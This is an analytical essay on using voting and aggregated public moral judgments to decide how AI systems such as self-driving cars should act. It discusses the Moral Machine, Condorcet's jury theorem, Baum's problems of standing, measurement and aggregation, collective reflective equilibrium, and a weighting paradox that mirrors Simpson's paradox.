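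People can also agree on something that is wrong. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that people once widely believed that women should be subordinate and that white people were superior. They also cite smaller studies of trolley dilemmas in which many people favored compatriots over foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. The Moral Machine did not ask about ethnicity or religion. If it had, the 2018 method would have learned weights for them as it did for other features. The designers' choice of features keeps such preferences out of the car's decisions, and nobody voted on that choice.

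The engineer's own opinion or a philosopher's theory could also serve as a substitute for the truth. To justify choosing society's view over these, a designer has to argue that it is more likely to be right or that using it is fairer. The first reason therefore depends on one of the other two.

### When mistakes cancel and when they don't

Conitzer and colleagues suggested that individual moral mistakes may cancel out when many people's judgments are combined. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, that each voter has the same probability p of choosing the right one, and that the voters' errors are independent. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below one half.

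Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. With three voters, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two in 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

A very large electorate magnifies even a slight tendency of voters to be right or wrong. With 1.3 million independent voters, the majority would be right about 99% of the time if each voter had a 50.1% chance of being right, and about 1% of the time if each had a 49.9% chance.

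These figures depend on voters' errors being independent, and a shared bias makes them correlated. Suppose that in 70% of dilemmas each voter is right with probability 75%, but that in the other 30% a common prejudice lowers this to 25%. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 101 voters is almost always right about the first kind of dilemma and almost always wrong about the second. It is therefore right about 70% of the time instead of 98%, and adding more voters doesn't help.

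Moral surveys can contain both independent and shared errors. People may change their minds about kidney patients largely independently of one another, but the distortion that Bigman and Gray attribute to the Moral Machine's format is shared across respondents.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents Delphi, a system that learned from crowdsourced moral judgments, describes how believers in objective moral truth could defend averaging. One person's guess at the number of marbles in a jar may be far off, but the average of many guesses is often close. If curved glass makes the jar look fuller than it is and everyone guesses too high, someone can discover the error by counting the marbles. Nobody can check moral judgments this way. A designer could test voters on cases with uncontroversial answers, but doing well on those is little evidence of how well they will judge the contested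 cases the system is meant to decide.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sees a deeper problem with the appeal to wise crowds. Claiming that a crowd gives better answers requires a standard of what is better. Using the crowd's own view as that standard would be circular, and someone who has an independent standard does not need the crowd to supply one. One can still coherently believe that a moral truth exists, that nobody knows it, and that crowds tend towards it. But then nobody can show that p is above one half, and if it is below, the theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, just as it makes the majority more likely to be right when p is above one half.

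The accuracy argument also conflicts with equal votes. If a designer knew that a voter was right only 40% of the time, the most accurate system would count that person's vote for the opposite option, which no fair election could do.

### A say for the people affected

The argument from fair procedure avoids these difficulties because it doesn't require voters to be right. Baum traces it to the intuition behind "no taxation without representation". Engineers have no special right to impose their moral views on everyone who crosses a road. But the argument works only if the people affected are the ones who vote and voting gives them a real say.

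Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part, and many were men in their twenties and thirties. Savulescu and colleagues are not too worried about this, because age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to the overall preferences. That is reassuring if the aim is to estimate public opinion, but it doesn't give a say to pedestrians who have never heard of the website.

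In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) define the stakeholders who should have a say in an AI system as all the people and groups it affects, which will often include the public at large. Organizations with technical expertise may speak for people who lack it. The paper's formal model leaves out the company that controls the system, because that company already decides how the system will work.

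Bachmann and colleagues doubt that stakeholders should always count equally, since a system may affect some much more than others. Equal treatment is also too easy to achieve, because a system that ignores everybody treats everybody the same. They want people to decide democratically how much each stakeholder counts, for example through a deliberative council advised by experts, but someone has to decide who sits on that council. They acknowledge that they have not specified exactly who the stakeholders are, because it depends on the setting.

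They do offer ways to test whether people have a real say. Stating your preferences should never get you a result you like less than the one you would have got by staying silent. Another test compares what a system does with and without the stakeholders' input. If they prefer the result without it, something has gone wrong. For a self-driving car, the version without input could be one that simply brakes and stays in its lane.

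Even the right voters have only an indirect say when models vote on their behalf. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) reports a comparison by Robert Post, who likens AI decisions to those of a jury that reflects public opinion instead of exercising its own judgment. The comparison is slightly unfair to virtual democracy, whose voters do exercise judgment when they answer the survey, but those are other cases, and nobody judges the one at hand. In Pittsburgh, a dispatcher could look at each donation before accepting the models' recommendation, but there is no time for a person to do this when a car's brakes fail.

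### Three moral choices before any vote

Baum argues that a vote cannot spare designers from making moral choices, because society has no single aggregate view to discover. Designers have to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation), and different decisions can produce very different machines.

Standing matters even for ordinary driving. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13% depending on their programming. A car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers gives no standing to the people who breathe its exhaust or live with its effect on the climate. Elections also routinely exclude children under 15, who make up about a quarter of the world's people. Babies, dogs and cats appear among the Moral Machine's victims, but they can't answer its questions, and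 neither can future generations. If these groups are to count, the designer has to choose who speaks for them.

Moral views are difficult to measure because people have several inconsistent ones, and the method determines which one appears. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her answers about how she ought to drive will save energy. Across 41 studies of how people value the future, the estimated discount rates ran from −6%, at which future gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which future gains count for nothing. Some of this spread arises because the studies covered different topics, but Baum attributes much of it to their methods.

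Savulescu and colleagues describe earlier research on self-driving cars in which 76% of participants wanted cars to save the most lives. Yet on a scale from 1 to 100, their willingness to buy a car that would protect them and their families was about 50, compared with 19 for one that would sacrifice them. A decision rule based on what people want cars to do would therefore differ from one based on which cars the same people would buy.

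Baum notes that preferences are hard to aggregate when people refuse to trade off their values. If one person holds that nobody may ever pollute excessively and another that nobody may ever restrict how people drive, both preferences could appear infinitely strong. A system could cap the strength of every preference, as Wang and colleagues do with weights, but that misrepresents what both people believe. Counting every interaction as a vote also gives more influence to people who interact more. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to be obscene from a small group of users who talked to it repeatedly, though many other people did not want this.

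A designer can't avoid making the three choices by putting them to a vote, because that vote would also need an electorate and a voting rule. In the United States, for example, women gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum adds that people could try to manipulate the aggregate, even by using fertility policy to change who makes up society.

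Baum concludes that a vote can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views. That reduction still has value, because choosing an electorate gives a designer less power than choosing directly who dies. Every democracy also began with choices that no earlier vote had authorized, but voters can amend a constitution through institutions they already accept. The public has no established way to amend a research team's list of 23 features. The Pittsburgh project went further than most by letting stakeholders decide how many votes each group should have, but the researchers still chose the stakeholders.

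### Public judgments as evidence

The philosopher John Harris rejects such surveys altogether. He calls the Moral Machine research "useless" and thinks it outrageous to let preferences collected this way decide who lives. Savulescu and colleagues reply that no moral theory is widely enough accepted to replace the survey. They add that moral theories rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, which are also sensitive to how a question is framed.

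Collective reflective equilibrium treats public judgments as evidence. It adapts a method of the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. In the collective version, policymakers first check that the survey sample is representative, that participants understood the questions, and that the answers don't depend on wording or order. They then compare the judgments that pass with several moral theories. A preference gains support when more theories agree with it, and policymakers drop it if most reasonable theories reject it, however popular it is.

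Savulescu and colleagues apply three moral theories to self-driving cars. Utilitarianism favors whatever produces the most well-being. Contractualism, in their simplified version, favors the rule you would choose if you didn't know which of the affected people you were. The Kantian approach forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others, and on a strict reading it gives everyone an equal chance.

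| Should the car consider it? | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Strict equal treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Yes | Yes | No | Strong case for yes |
| Sex | No | No | No | No |
| Age | Yes, favoring the young | Probably, if the difference is large | No | Perhaps, for large differences |
| Disability | Depends on its effect on well-being | Perhaps, if very severe | No | Needs more evidence |

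The contractualist argument for saving the larger group is based on each person's chance of survival. If one person is in danger in one place and five in another, someone who doesn't know which of the six they are has a five-in-six chance of survival under a rule that saves the larger group, and a one-in-two chance under a coin toss. In a survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite, 107 of 109 people would also save the five. But Moral Machine visitors on the whole preferred to spare women, a preference that the contractualist procedure rejects and the 2018 system would have kept.

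The survey also suggests that small differences should sometimes be ignored. When one infant could expect to live 40 years and another 41, participants tended to prefer a coin toss. The kidney exchange algorithm instead uses any difference in weight to break a tie.

Agreement between theories is weaker evidence than it looks because the theories are not all independent, a problem that can also affect agreement between voters. Savulescu and colleagues cite research showing that people who choose without knowing who they will be often choose as utilitarians would. Utilitarianism and contractualism therefore do not provide independent support for a decision. A different selection of theories could also change the table.

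One objection is that this procedure hands the decision back to experts. Savulescu and colleagues concede that a relatively small group makes the final policy, which they consider unavoidable for complicated technologies. They want citizens' juries to deliberate first and policymakers to work from the public's intuitions instead of their own. But the group still has a lot of discretion. For example, some people regard a preference for saving those without disabilities as prejudice that the screening should remove, while others think it reflects a real difference in well-being. Whoever does the screening may settle that dispute before the comparison with theories begins.

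The procedure also has no fixed rule for handling a popular judgment that some theories support and others reject. Savulescu (2025) wrote in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* that it is "not exactly clear" whether to modify the theory or the intuition when they conflict.

*Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* (Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, 2026) compares their procedure with a referendum on whether health services should consider patients' responsibility for their own illnesses. They argue that a referendum gives only a coarse answer, while their procedure can take account of people's reasons and conditions and screen out prejudice. This is a good argument that the resulting policy would be better reasoned, but it doesn't settle who should appoint the people who do the screening.

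The objection is weaker as a defense of the voting systems, because their designers also use their own judgment when they choose features, voters and an aggregation method. Collective reflective equilibrium at least requires the people in charge to give moral reasons for overruling the public, and others can then dispute those reasons.

### A unanimous preference that loses

Weighing moral theories against one another is a kind of aggregation. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (not the Seth Baum discussed above) and Slavkovik distinguish it from combining different people's views. The two can overlap, for example when a system weights each theory by the share of people who support it.

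Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, study systems of this kind and argue that the weights should depend on the situation. Survey dilemmas leave out details that matter. Suppose people say that a car in a tunnel should crash into the wall, killing its passenger, to spare three pedestrians. In a real, wider tunnel, the car might also be able to scrape along the wall, with some risk of injuring the passenger and seriously injuring one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil suggest that sacrificing the passenger may then go beyond what morality requires. The 2018 system can't account for this possibility, because it gives each alternative the same score whatever other options are available.

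Adjusting the weights has a surprising consequence. In one example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that many patients may need, and the right room contains one unconscious patient. The robot uses two moral theories, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Under act utilitarianism, it calculates the consequences of every action. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows a moral rule if one applies and calculates consequences only if none does. Saving the left room scores higher under both theories.

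| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Average with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Average with weights adjusted to the context | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot has little computing power, so it multiplies the weight of any judgment based on calculation by 0.1. Both judgments about the left room are calculations, so their weights become 0.06 and 0.04, and rescaling them to add up to one restores 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism relies on a rule about saving lives, so it keeps its full weight of 0.4, while the other theory's weight falls to 0.06. After rescaling, these weights are about 0.87 and 0.13. The right room now scores 0.87 × 3 = 2.61 and wins, although the left room ranks higher under both theories.

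This is a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose one university department admits 80% of women and 75% of men, and another admits 20% of women and 15% of men. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first department and 80 of 100 women apply to the second, the university admits 63 men and 32 women. Women do better in each department, but most of them apply to the one that is harder to get into. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to the departments, and the right room gets most of its score from the theory that scores both rooms highly.

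Szabo and Modgil prove that such reversals are possible for a broad class of methods whenever context can change the weights freely for each action. They think this shows the limits of methods that ignore context, and don't consider it a defect.

The example does not fully support that conclusion. There may be good reason to distrust the left room's scores, since both come from unreliable calculations, but rescaling removes that doubt and leaves its average at 2.2. The right room wins because the robot uses different weights for the two rooms. If it used the adjusted weights of 0.13 and 0.87 for both, the left room would win by 3.61 to 2.61. A system can therefore adapt its weights to the situation and still respect unanimous preferences, as long as it applies the same weights to every option in a decision.

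The same caution applies to weighting people by how much a decision affects them. Bachmann and colleagues suggest giving priority to stakeholders whom a particular outcome affects especially strongly. If the two rows of scores in the table came from two people instead of two theories, and each person's weight varied with how much each option affected them, the system could choose an option that both considered worse. Giving each person one weight for the whole decision, based on their stake across all the options, would prevent this.
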